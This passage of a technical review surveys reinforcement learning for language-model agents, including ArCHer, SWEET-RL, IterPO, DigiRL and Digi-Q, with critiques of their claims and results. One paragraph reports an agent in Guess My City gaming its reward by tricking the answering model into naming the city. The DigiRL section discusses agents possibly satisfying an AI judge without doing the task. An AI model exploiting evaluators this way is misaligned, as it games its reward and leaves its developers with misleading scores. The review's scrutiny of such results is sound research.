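$$J_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D,\; a \sim \pi}\left[A(s,a) \sum_{i=1}^{L} \log \pi(a_i \mid s, a_{<i})\right]$$

Here $a_i$ is the $i$-th of the reply's $L$ tokens. The program minimizes the first two objectives and maximizes this one. This makes every token in the reply more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The method is known as REINFORCE. Nobody needs to answer these replies, so this step takes computation but no interaction. It is ordinary reinforcement learning on single replies, with the critic in place of a model of human preferences, and developers could use PPO instead of REINFORCE.

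Giving every token in a reply the same advantage is crude when replies are long. For Guess My City, Zhou and colleagues added a network that predicts the advantage from the unfinished reply, and subtracted its prediction from the reward. This greatly improved results but required extra training.

### A bound on the critic's error

In the paper's main theorem, Zhou and colleagues prove an upper limit on the average squared error of each kind of critic's advantage estimates, given the same amount of data. The limit for the token-level critic is larger by a factor of $\gamma\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the maximum number of tokens in a reply. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and replies of up to 64 tokens, the factor is 0.95 × 8 = 7.6, which makes the limit on root-mean-square error about 2.8 times as large.

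The square root comes from two opposing effects. Errors in a token-level critic can build up over $L$ times as many steps, but splitting each reply into tokens also provides $L$ times as many training examples, which partly offsets the added error.

These are worst-case limits, and the actual errors may be far below them, so a token-level critic could still be more accurate on a particular task. The proof also assumes that the critic can represent the result of every backup exactly and that the data cover everything the policy might do. It applies to evaluating a fixed policy, whereas ArCHer's policy keeps changing. Zhou and colleagues did not measure the two kinds of error in an experiment, so the theorem is a reason to expect turn-level critics to be more accurate, but it doesn't show how much more accurate they usually are.

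### GPT-2 against PPO, CHAI and GPT-3.5

The online experiments used Detective Game, a text adventure; Twenty Questions and Guess My City, both from LMRL-Gym; a version of Twenty Questions with 10 possible words instead of 157; and WebShop, a simulated online store. In WebShop, the agent searches for a requested product, selects options such as size and color, and gets a score between 0 and 1 for how well its purchase matches the request.

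Zhou and colleagues compared ArCHer with PPO, filtered behavior cloning on the best tenth of recent games, and a version of CHAI that kept learning online. On the four tasks other than WebShop, the published curves show the median of three training runs. ArCHer finished ahead of all three methods on every task except Detective Game, where it matched the best of them. CHAI often improved faster at first but leveled off, and Zhou and colleagues suspect that its fixed language model limited its performance. CHAI also took about four times as long to run.

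Learning became unstable when the replay buffer held only the latest 48 games of Guess My City, so reusing older games mattered. Replacing the Bellman backups with Monte Carlo returns sped up learning at first but made it unreliable later, even with a buffer limited to games from the three latest policies.

On WebShop, the trained GPT-2 also beat GPT-3.5 with two kinds of expert-written prompt. But the researchers had trained GPT-2 on the same 100 shopping requests they used for this comparison, whereas GPT-3.5 had only its prompt. One of the prompts also worked much worse than in its original study, because OpenAI had withdrawn the model it was written for. The result shows that training can make a very small model competitive on a narrow task, but not that GPT-2 had become better at shopping tasks in general.

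In Guess My City, the agent learned to trick the model answering its questions into naming the city. The researchers blocked any answer containing the name, but odd behavior remained. In one sample game, the agent asks whether the city is London, and the model answers no. The agent then repeats the question several times in one message, and the model answers yes. Scores on this task therefore partly reflect weaknesses in the answering model.

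### One hundred times fewer samples

According to the abstract, ArCHer is about 100 times more sample-efficient than existing on-policy methods. The figure comes from Twenty Questions, where an agent that never finds the word scores −20. PPO needed more than 100,000 samples to raise its average score just above −17, while ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000.

The comparison covers one on-policy method on one task, and the threshold is low. In the same paper's offline experiments, imitation of the recorded games scored −16.8 without any reinforcement learning. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how many games either method needs to become good at Twenty Questions.

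The settings listed for this task raise a further doubt, because only the critic learns during the first 2,560 games (20 warm-up rounds of 128 games each). If these settings produced the published curve, ArCHer passed the threshold before its policy had learned anything from playing.

ArCHer clearly did better than PPO with the same number of games. Zhou and colleagues found that PPO improved steadily only with at least 1,024 new games for each update, and it discarded those games afterward. But this experiment doesn't show that ArCHer is 100 times more sample-efficient in general. The factor of 100 also counts only interactions with the environment, not the computation for ArCHer's many critic updates.

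### Recorded games and a larger model

Zhou and colleagues also trained ArCHer offline on 100,000 recorded games of Twenty Questions. When they used REINFORCE as before, the agent's score fell to −20, the lowest possible. The policy drifted toward replies that the critic overrated, and there were no new games to correct the critic's errors.

The best offline version combined ILQL's optimistic value estimates with advantage-weighted regression, which only imitates replies in the data. It scored −14.1, compared with −15.4 for filtered behavior cloning. Using the same imitation method with value estimates that were not optimistic scored −14.5, so most of the improvement did not depend on optimism. Adding an imitation term to REINFORCE prevented the collapse but only raised the score to −15.3.

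The comparison does not include ILQL, which Hong and colleagues later reported scored −14.2 on this task. Scores from different papers are only roughly comparable, but these do not suggest that learning values for whole turns instead of tokens made the offline agent much better.

The largest model in the study was Mistral 7B, which has about 70 times as many parameters as the GPT-2 policy. On the 10-word version of Twenty Questions, it learned much faster than GPT-2 and needed no initial imitation training. This shows that ArCHer can train a 7-billion-parameter model, but the test included no other training method, so it doesn't show whether ArCHer would still outperform other methods at that size.

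### On-policy training became the norm

ArCHer was justified partly by the claim that on-policy methods "quickly become impractical" for agents, because they can't reuse past interactions and new ones are slow and expensive to collect. This has turned out to be wrong as a general claim. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GRPO, an on-policy method, as "rapidly becoming the standard for agentic training", and *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) presents it as a highly efficient alternative to PPO for training agents.

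In GRPO for agents, the model attempts the same task several times. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed with a reward of 1 and the others get 0, each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Every token the model wrote during an attempt gets that attempt's advantage.

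This requires many new interactions, but they are easy to generate when the environment is a program that developers can copy and restart, as in coding or simulated web browsing. GRPO also needs no memory for a critic, which cuts memory use by about half compared with PPO, according to *RC-GRPO* (2026). In *AgentGym-RL* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO on games and search tasks outscored a 7-billion-parameter one trained with REINFORCE++, another on-policy method without a critic.

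*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, describes ArCHer as a pioneer of hierarchical multi-turn training for language model agents. The problem that ArCHer addressed persists. The survey cites a software engineering setup in which attempts averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If an attempt fails because of one wrong tool call in the third turn, GRPO penalizes dozens of correct later actions as much as the mistake.

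Reusing old data can still help. In *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026), a simple off-policy method matched or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and programming while using significantly fewer samples. Those tasks need only one reply, and the method has no critic, so the result supports ArCHer's reuse of old data but not its turn-level values.

### What a turn-level critic still adds

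In *Turn-PPO*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested values for whole turns in on-policy training. They trained models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on WebShop and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle where a wrong move can be impossible to undo. GRPO training often collapsed abruptly, and PPO was more stable. They then changed PPO's critic to estimate values once per turn instead of once per token, and reported a further improvement without extra computation.

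Turn-PPO's explanation differs from ArCHer's theorem. Within a reply, each step adds one token to the text, but between replies a whole web page may arrive at once. A token-level critic has to learn both kinds of step together, which makes its estimates less accurate. Turn-PPO therefore keeps ArCHer's turn-level values, but it drops the reuse of old data.

Critics don't help everywhere, however. In Zhu, Jin and colleagues' *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), PPO with a critic beat GRPO on a grid game and a tool-use benchmark but lost on programming and database queries. GiGPO, an extension of GRPO, assigns credit more finely without a critic by comparing actions taken from identical states in different attempts. *MetaResearcher* (2026) cites a gain of more than 12 percent for GiGPO over GRPO on the household tasks of ALFWorld.

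### SWEET-RL: a critic with the answer

*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a Meta project that again included Levine, uses information that an agent lacks but its trainers often have. In the main task, Llama-3.1-8B writes a Python function for a simulated colleague whose initial description leaves out important details. The agent has up to ten rounds to ask questions, and succeeds if its code passes ten hidden tests. The critic, unlike the agent, gets the reference solution $c$, so it can judge whether a question is about something that matters.

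This critic is a second copy of Llama, and it stores its estimates in token probabilities, much as Q-SFT does:

$$A(s,a,c) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log\frac{p(a_i \mid s, a_{<i}, c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(a_i \mid s, a_{<i}, c)}$$

Here $p$ comes from the critic and $p_{\text{ref}}$ from the original model. Training uses pairs of recorded conversations about the same task and raises the total advantage of the more successful one relative to the other. The agent then writes 16 candidate replies for each turn, the critic ranks them, and training makes those in the upper half more likely than those in the lower half.

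| Llama-3.1-8B on the programming task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No further training | 22.4% |
| Imitation of successful conversations | 28.2% |
| Preference training on whole conversations, no critic | 34.4% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% |
| SWEET-RL without the reference solution | 31.2% |
| SWEET-RL with an ordinary numerical critic | 36.2% |

SWEET-RL matched the 40.4 percent that GPT-4o, a much stronger general model at the time, scored without training on the task. But without the reference solution, the agent did worse with the critic than with preference training alone. The benefit therefore depends on having a known answer for each training task. The numerical critic, which is closer to ArCHer's, lost most of the advantage even with the reference solution. The researchers argue that this is because predicting a number makes poor use of what a language model learned in pretraining. Hong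 and colleagues had made the same argument for Q-SFT.

All this training was offline. The paper leaves out PPO and similar on-policy methods on the grounds that collaboration with real people is costly. But in these experiments a larger Llama model played the colleague, so an online comparison would have been possible.

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents*, Zhen, Yu and colleagues (2026) later trained Mistral 7B offline with nearly the same techniques as ArCHer's offline version, namely optimistic turn-level values and advantage-weighted regression. The model completed 97 percent of unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, compared with 75 percent for an earlier hierarchical method. Their agent also divides tasks into parts and replaces the long history with a short summary of its progress. Imitation with these changes already outperformed the earlier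 methods, so the critic accounts for only part of the improvement.

### When the other side is a person

The argument against on-policy training is strongest for agents that talk to people. GRPO needs several attempts at the same task, but a company can't restart a conversation with a customer. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues point out in *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2026) that real users are generally unavailable during training and that faithful simulated users are hard to build. Companies more often deploy a model, record its conversations for days or weeks, retrain it on those conversations and redeploy it.

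Their method, IterPO, fits this cycle. A turn-level critic learns from the Monte Carlo returns of the latest conversations, and GRPO then trains the model on single replies, with the critic's Q-values as rewards. This resembles ArCHer without Bellman backups or a store of older data. The researchers, at Meta and Columbia University, compared the two in six negotiation games, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on each side. Each method ran for four rounds of 400 conversations each. The scores below are for new scenarios and are higher for good deals reached quickly.

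| Method | Craigslist sale | Splitting money | Dividing items | Camping supplies | Job offer | Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Multi-turn PPO | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| ArCHer, offline version | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| GRPO, ignoring later turns | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
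| IterPO | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

ArCHer beat PPO in all six games, which supports the original claim for settings where interaction is scarce. However, PPO had only 400 conversations per round, far fewer than it normally gets from a simulator. IterPO beat ArCHer in five games, so Bellman backups were not necessary in conversations this short. Jiang and colleagues expect Monte Carlo returns to be less reliable in very long or unpredictable interactions, where backups might still help.

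The version of GRPO that ignored later turns also beat ArCHer in three of the six games, so planning ahead evidently mattered less in some of these negotiations than a good method for improving single replies. Even IterPO used 1,600 conversations per game, while Zhou and colleagues suggested in *ArCHer* that training with live human partners might be limited to about 100.

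## Learning to operate a phone: DigiRL and Digi-Q

In *DigiRL*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to operate Android phones from screenshots, whereas ArCHer's agents read and wrote text. The policy is AutoUI, a 1.3-billion-parameter vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text). It had already learned to imitate human demonstrations from Android in the Wild, a large collection of phone tasks. On each turn (a "step" in the paper), the model receives the instruction and the last two screenshots. It outputs a tap or swipe at particular coordinates, text to type, or a press of the Home, Back or Enter button.

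The agent practiced two kinds of task. General tasks mostly asked for information, such as the menu at Burger King, and allowed 10 turns. Shopping tasks allowed 20 turns. The agent had to go to one of five store websites and, in most cases, also search for a product or open the first result. The researchers left out Amazon and anything involving a shopping cart, because these often require visitors to prove that they are human. The agent visited real websites through emulators, which are programs that behave like an Android phone. Up to 64 ran in parallel, because collecting attempts was the slowest part of training.

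### Gemini decides what counts as success

Online training needs a reward for every attempt, and writing a separate checking program for each task would take too long. Bai and colleagues instead used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as an automatic judge. It receives the instruction, the current screenshot and a few human-labeled examples, and outputs "success" or "failure". A success ends the attempt with a reward of 1, and an agent that runs out of turns gets 0.

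The standard for information tasks is lenient. In one labeled example, the task is to find a good restaurant in Portland, and a Google results page with a few restaurants on a map counts as success.

The same judge also produced the test scores, so an agent could in principle have learned to satisfy Gemini without doing the task. To check for this, people also judged the attempts, and for almost all agents the success rates based on their judgments were within 3 points of Gemini's. Large-scale cheating is therefore unlikely, but Gemini could still have misjudged individual attempts, because wrongly passed and wrongly failed attempts can cancel out in the success rate.

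### Two filters, then imitation

Training begins offline with about 500 recorded attempts by AutoUI and continues online with about 1,000 new ones. DigiRL trains two value networks to deal with two problems in filtered behavior cloning, which imitates every action in every successful attempt. Many of the successes are on easy tasks the agent can already do, and even a successful attempt may include useless taps.

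The first network estimates the probability of success from the instruction alone. Each attempt's score is its reward minus this estimate. A success scores 0.8 if the estimate was 20 percent and 0.1 if it was 90 percent. DigiRL keeps a fixed share of the attempts, those with the highest scores, so the agent learns most from its successes on hard tasks. During the offline phase, DigiRL skips this filter and uses all successful attempts.

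The second network estimates the probability of success from the current state. DigiRL uses it to calculate an advantage for each action:

$$A = \lambda^{k} R + \left(1 - \lambda^{k} R\right)\left(r + V(s') - V(s)\right)$$

$R$ is 1 if the whole attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed, $k$ is the number of turns left, $r$ is the immediate reward, which is zero before the last turn, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The formula mixes the Monte Carlo return, which depends partly on luck, with the change in estimated value, which depends on the accuracy of the network. The policy imitates an action only if $A$ is above a threshold of one divided by the maximum number of turns. This threshold is 0.1 for general tasks and 0.05 for shopping.

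Suppose a tap raises the estimated chance of success from 0.4 to 0.6 with two turns left. If the attempt succeeds, the advantage is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.40. If it fails, the advantage is 0.20, which is still above the 0.1 threshold, so a good action in a failed attempt can pass this filter. But the task-level filter ranks every failure below every success, so failures reach the second filter only when there are too few successes to fill the fixed share.

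On general tasks, the formula also passes an action that didn't change the estimated chance of success, if it was one of the last four in a successful attempt. The trained agent's successful attempts took only four or five turns on average, so the second filter mainly removes actions that lowered the estimate.

The policy learns from the remaining actions by ordinary supervised training. Bai and colleagues describe this as advantage-weighted regression with every weight set to 0 or 1. Both value networks learn from Monte Carlo returns rather than the Bellman backups used in ILQL and ArCHer.

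### Most of the gain also came with the simpler method

The table shows success rates on 96 test tasks of each kind.

| Method | General | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V with AppAgent prompts | 17.7% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with AppAgent prompts | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| AutoUI, the starting model | 14.6% | 17.7% |
| CogAgent, 18 billion parameters, imitation | 25.0% | 38.5% |
| Filtered behavior cloning, offline | 50.7% | 45.8% |
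| DigiRL, offline | 62.8% | 45.8% |
| Filtered behavior cloning, offline then online | 61.5% | 57.8% |
| DigiRL, offline then online | 71.9% | 67.2% |

On shopping tasks, DigiRL improved on its starting model by 49.5 points, the headline figure in the abstract. Filtered behavior cloning, with the same emulators and the same judge, improved on it by 40.1 points. Letting the agent practice and training it to imitate its successes was therefore enough to get about four fifths of the gain, and the proportion is nearly the same on general tasks.

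DigiRL's remaining lead of about ten points is a difference of nine or ten test tasks, averaged over two online training runs per method. A single score on 96 tasks has a standard error of about five points, so neither lead is conclusive by itself. But DigiRL also led by 10 and 15 points on the training tasks, so its advantage is probably real. The offline results are less clear, because the two methods tied on the shopping test and filtered cloning did about five points better on both sets of training tasks.

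GPT-4V and Gemini were only prompted, while DigiRL was trained on hundreds of similar tasks. In one attempt, GPT-4V tapped the "x" that clears the search box, mistaking it for the search button, then continued as if it had reached newegg.com. The comparison shows that prompting worked badly with the models of early 2024, but not how well GPT-4V would have done with the same training.

Some figures in the paper's text don't match its table. The text gives DigiRL's scores as 75 percent on general tasks and 61.4 percent on shopping tasks. The conclusion gives 68.2 percent, which is the score on shopping tasks used for training. The paper also describes DigiRL as 1,000 times more sample-efficient than earlier on-policy training on MiniWoB++, a set of simplified web pages. This figure compares about a thousand attempts with about a million on different tasks, so it is weak evidence about the algorithms.

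Bai and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time on the shopping tasks. Training the value networks to classify attempts as successes or failures, instead of minimizing squared error, improved performance by about 12 percent. The turn-level filter improved it by about as much. With only the task-level filter, the agent learned about 25 percent faster than with filtered cloning. Keeping or discarding each action outright worked about as well as the usual graded weights, extensively tuned.

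DigiRL needs fewer turns than filtered cloning on general tasks. In successful shopping attempts, however, one DigiRL run averaged 7.2 turns and one filtered-cloning run averaged 6.9, an exception to the paper's claim that DigiRL consistently needs fewer.

### A frozen agent got worse within days

One argument for online training is that websites change. Bai and colleagues trained an agent on attempts from June 1 to 3, 2024, and followed two copies of it from June 7 to 11. The copy that kept learning maintained its success rate on shopping tasks, while the frozen copy gradually got worse. This is a single comparison over a few days, but later work suggests the problem is common.

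*AndroidReality* (Liu, Da and colleagues, 2026) adds pop-ups, delays and changes of font or layout to AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 phone tasks. All eight open-source agents tested lost between 13 and 36 points. Changes to the screen's appearance lowered scores most consistently, because agents kept tapping where a button would normally have been. Delays and lost taps mattered less, since the agents usually tried again. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether continued online training would help.

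### Digi-Q: choosing among taps that nobody tried

DigiRL's value networks can score an action only after the agent has taken it and the next screenshot has appeared, whereas a Q-function can compare several possible taps on the same screen without the agent trying any of them. *Digi-Q* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trains a Q-function entirely from recorded attempts.

The critic is built on LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. Such models can describe a screen but are poor at predicting what a tap will do. A critic that relies on them tends to give every action on a screen nearly the same value, which makes it useless for choosing between actions. The researchers therefore first fine-tuned LLaVA to predict whether an action will noticeably change the screen. For example, a tap on the search button brings up a new page, while a tap just beside it changes almost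 nothing. They got the labels by comparing the screenshots before and after each recorded action, so nobody had to write them by hand.

They then froze LLaVA and trained a small network on its internal representations, using the same turn-level Bellman backup as ArCHer. This stage trains only about 1 percent of the parameters. In a separate test with a 3-billion-parameter model, they trained the whole model as the critic with Bellman backups. Beyond a certain point, more training made that critic less accurate.

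To train the policy, a model that imitates the recorded data proposes 16 actions for each recorded state. The critic picks the best one, $a^*$, and the policy learns to imitate it if its value is above the value of the state:

$$J_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\mathbb{1}\left(Q(s,a^*) > V(s)\right)\log \pi(a^* \mid s)\right], \qquad a^* = \arg\max_{i \le 16} Q(s,a_i)$$

CHAI also had a critic choose among a language model's suggestions, but it needed the critic during every conversation. Digi-Q uses its critic only in training, after which the policy works alone. *VLM Q-Learning* (Grigsby, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also trains the policy to imitate only what its critic rates well, but that critic scores single tokens and shares one model with the policy.

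Digi-Q succeeded on 71.2 percent of general tasks and 58.0 percent of shopping tasks, compared with 59.0 and 47.6 percent for DigiRL trained offline. The 21.2 percent improvement given in the abstract is relative and corresponds to about 11 percentage points. DigiRL with online training scored 74.5 and 57.3 percent, so Digi-Q came close without new interaction.

These scores can't be compared directly between the two papers. Online DigiRL had reached 67.2 percent on shopping a year earlier. Since then, Newegg had begun to block the agent frequently, and Costco's site no longer let it press Enter. But the starting model's score rose from 17.7 to 25.0 percent, so these website changes can't explain all the differences.

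Further experiments on the shopping tasks changed one part of Digi-Q at a time:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Digi-Q | 58.0% |
| Features from smaller image and text models | 47.6% |
| LLaVA features without fine-tuning | 31.9% |
| Critic trained on Monte Carlo returns | 37.5% |
| Policy trained with REINFORCE, as in ArCHer | 37.5% |
| Policy trained with advantage-weighted regression | 19.4% |
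| Policy that collected the data | 25.0% |

Bellman backups improved Digi-Q's performance by about 20 points, whereas plain Monte Carlo values had beaten ILQL on the conversation tasks in LMRL-Gym. Digi-Q's backups may have worked better because they cross whole turns and train only a small network on stable features.

With the same critic, Digi-Q also scored about 20 points higher than REINFORCE, the policy update used in ArCHer. Offline, REINFORCE can push the policy toward untested actions, as it had with ArCHer's own offline agent. The comparison is not fully direct, though, because REINFORCE and AWR learned only from the one recorded action in each state, while Digi-Q chose among 16. ArCHer's original update, unlike the version tested here, also generates new actions. The low score for AWR is hard to generalize too, since DigiRL's simplified form of it reached 47.6 percent offline with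 a simpler value network.

### Does training mainly teach recovery?

In the DigiRL study, people sorted each agent's failures by cause, and reinforcement learning most consistently reduced failures to recover from a mistake. In one such failure, the imitation-trained agent was asked about the menu at In-N-Out, opened voice input by accident, and stayed there until it ran out of turns. Bai and colleagues argue that human demonstrations rarely include such situations, while an agent that practices makes its own mistakes and learns to recover from them. Failure counts can't confirm this explanation, though, because an agent that makes fewer mistakes will also get stuck less often.

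Zhu and colleagues distinguished between these two explanations by comparing a model's choices in identical situations before and after GRPO training. They used a grid game, where they could calculate the exact value of every move, and a programming task, where they scored each version of the code by the tests it passed. In ordinary situations, drawn equally from both models' attempts, the trained model chose the better action only 42.8 percent of the time in the game and 46.8 percent in programming. Right after an error, it chose the better action 65.7 percent of the time in the game and 67.3 percent in programming.

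The trained model also needed enough turns to benefit from this. With the full ten turns, it solved 59.0 percent of the programming tasks in at least one of eight attempts, compared with 48.3 percent for the untrained model. With a quarter of the turns, it solved 29.2 percent, compared with 34.0 percent for the untrained model. Varying the turn limit during training raised the score under the shorter limit to 38.1 percent without lowering the score at ten turns.

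The researchers created most of the errors in this study artificially, by making a random bad move in the game or having a smaller model damage the code. But a test with 191 real failed tool calls gave a similar result. The trained model corrected 41.4 percent of them on its next action, compared with 27.2 percent for the untrained model. The pattern also depends on the training method. In the grid game, a model trained with GiGPO instead of GRPO chose better in ordinary situations too.

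These results support the DigiRL team's explanation, but they don't come from phone tasks. In *AndroidFlux*, Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026) used phone tasks, restoring emulators to the moment after an agent's first mistake and letting other agents take over. GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, a model specialized for operating screens, completed 56.3 percent of 80 tasks from the beginning but only 32.5 percent after a mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 55.0 percent from the beginning and 50.0 percent after a mistake. Agents with similar scores on an ordinary benchmark can differ greatly in how well they recover from mistakes.

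Lim and colleagues also trained a small model with an offline form of GRPO. When it trained only on situations just after a mistake, its recovery rate rose from 21.5 to 30.8 percent, but its success rate from a normal start fell from 20.0 to 18.5 percent. Training on a mixture of situations improved both rates over their original values, to 26.2 percent for recovery and 27.7 percent from a normal start. Recovery therefore depends heavily on which situations the training covers, and reinforcement learning does not automatically teach it.

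### Phone and computer agents in 2026

General-purpose models have improved a lot since GPT-4V failed more than four fifths of DigiRL's tasks. When Lim and colleagues tested current agents on AndroidWorld, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 65.5 percent of the tasks without any training by the researchers. The best system, MobileRun, completed 81.9 percent. It adds planning and self-correction to Gemini Flash 3.0, which completed 49.1 percent with a simple prompt. In 2024, Bai and colleagues found that AppAgent's prompting added at most five points, and concluded that there was little room for improvement without fine-tuning. That conclusion no longer holds, although the developers of current models may have already trained them to operate screens.

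Agents still have plenty of room to improve on harder tests. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) reports that MAI-UI-235B scores 76.7 percent on AndroidWorld but 39.7 percent on MobileWorld, which has longer tasks that involve several apps. For desktop computer tasks, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0 percent in August. The newer OSWorld 2.0 gives partial credit for unfinished tasks, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 72.6 percent at about 40 minutes per task. Partial credit raises scores considerably. On a modified version of the test, the leaderboard site Steel.dev lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9 percent with partial credit and 41.7 percent when only fully completed tasks count.
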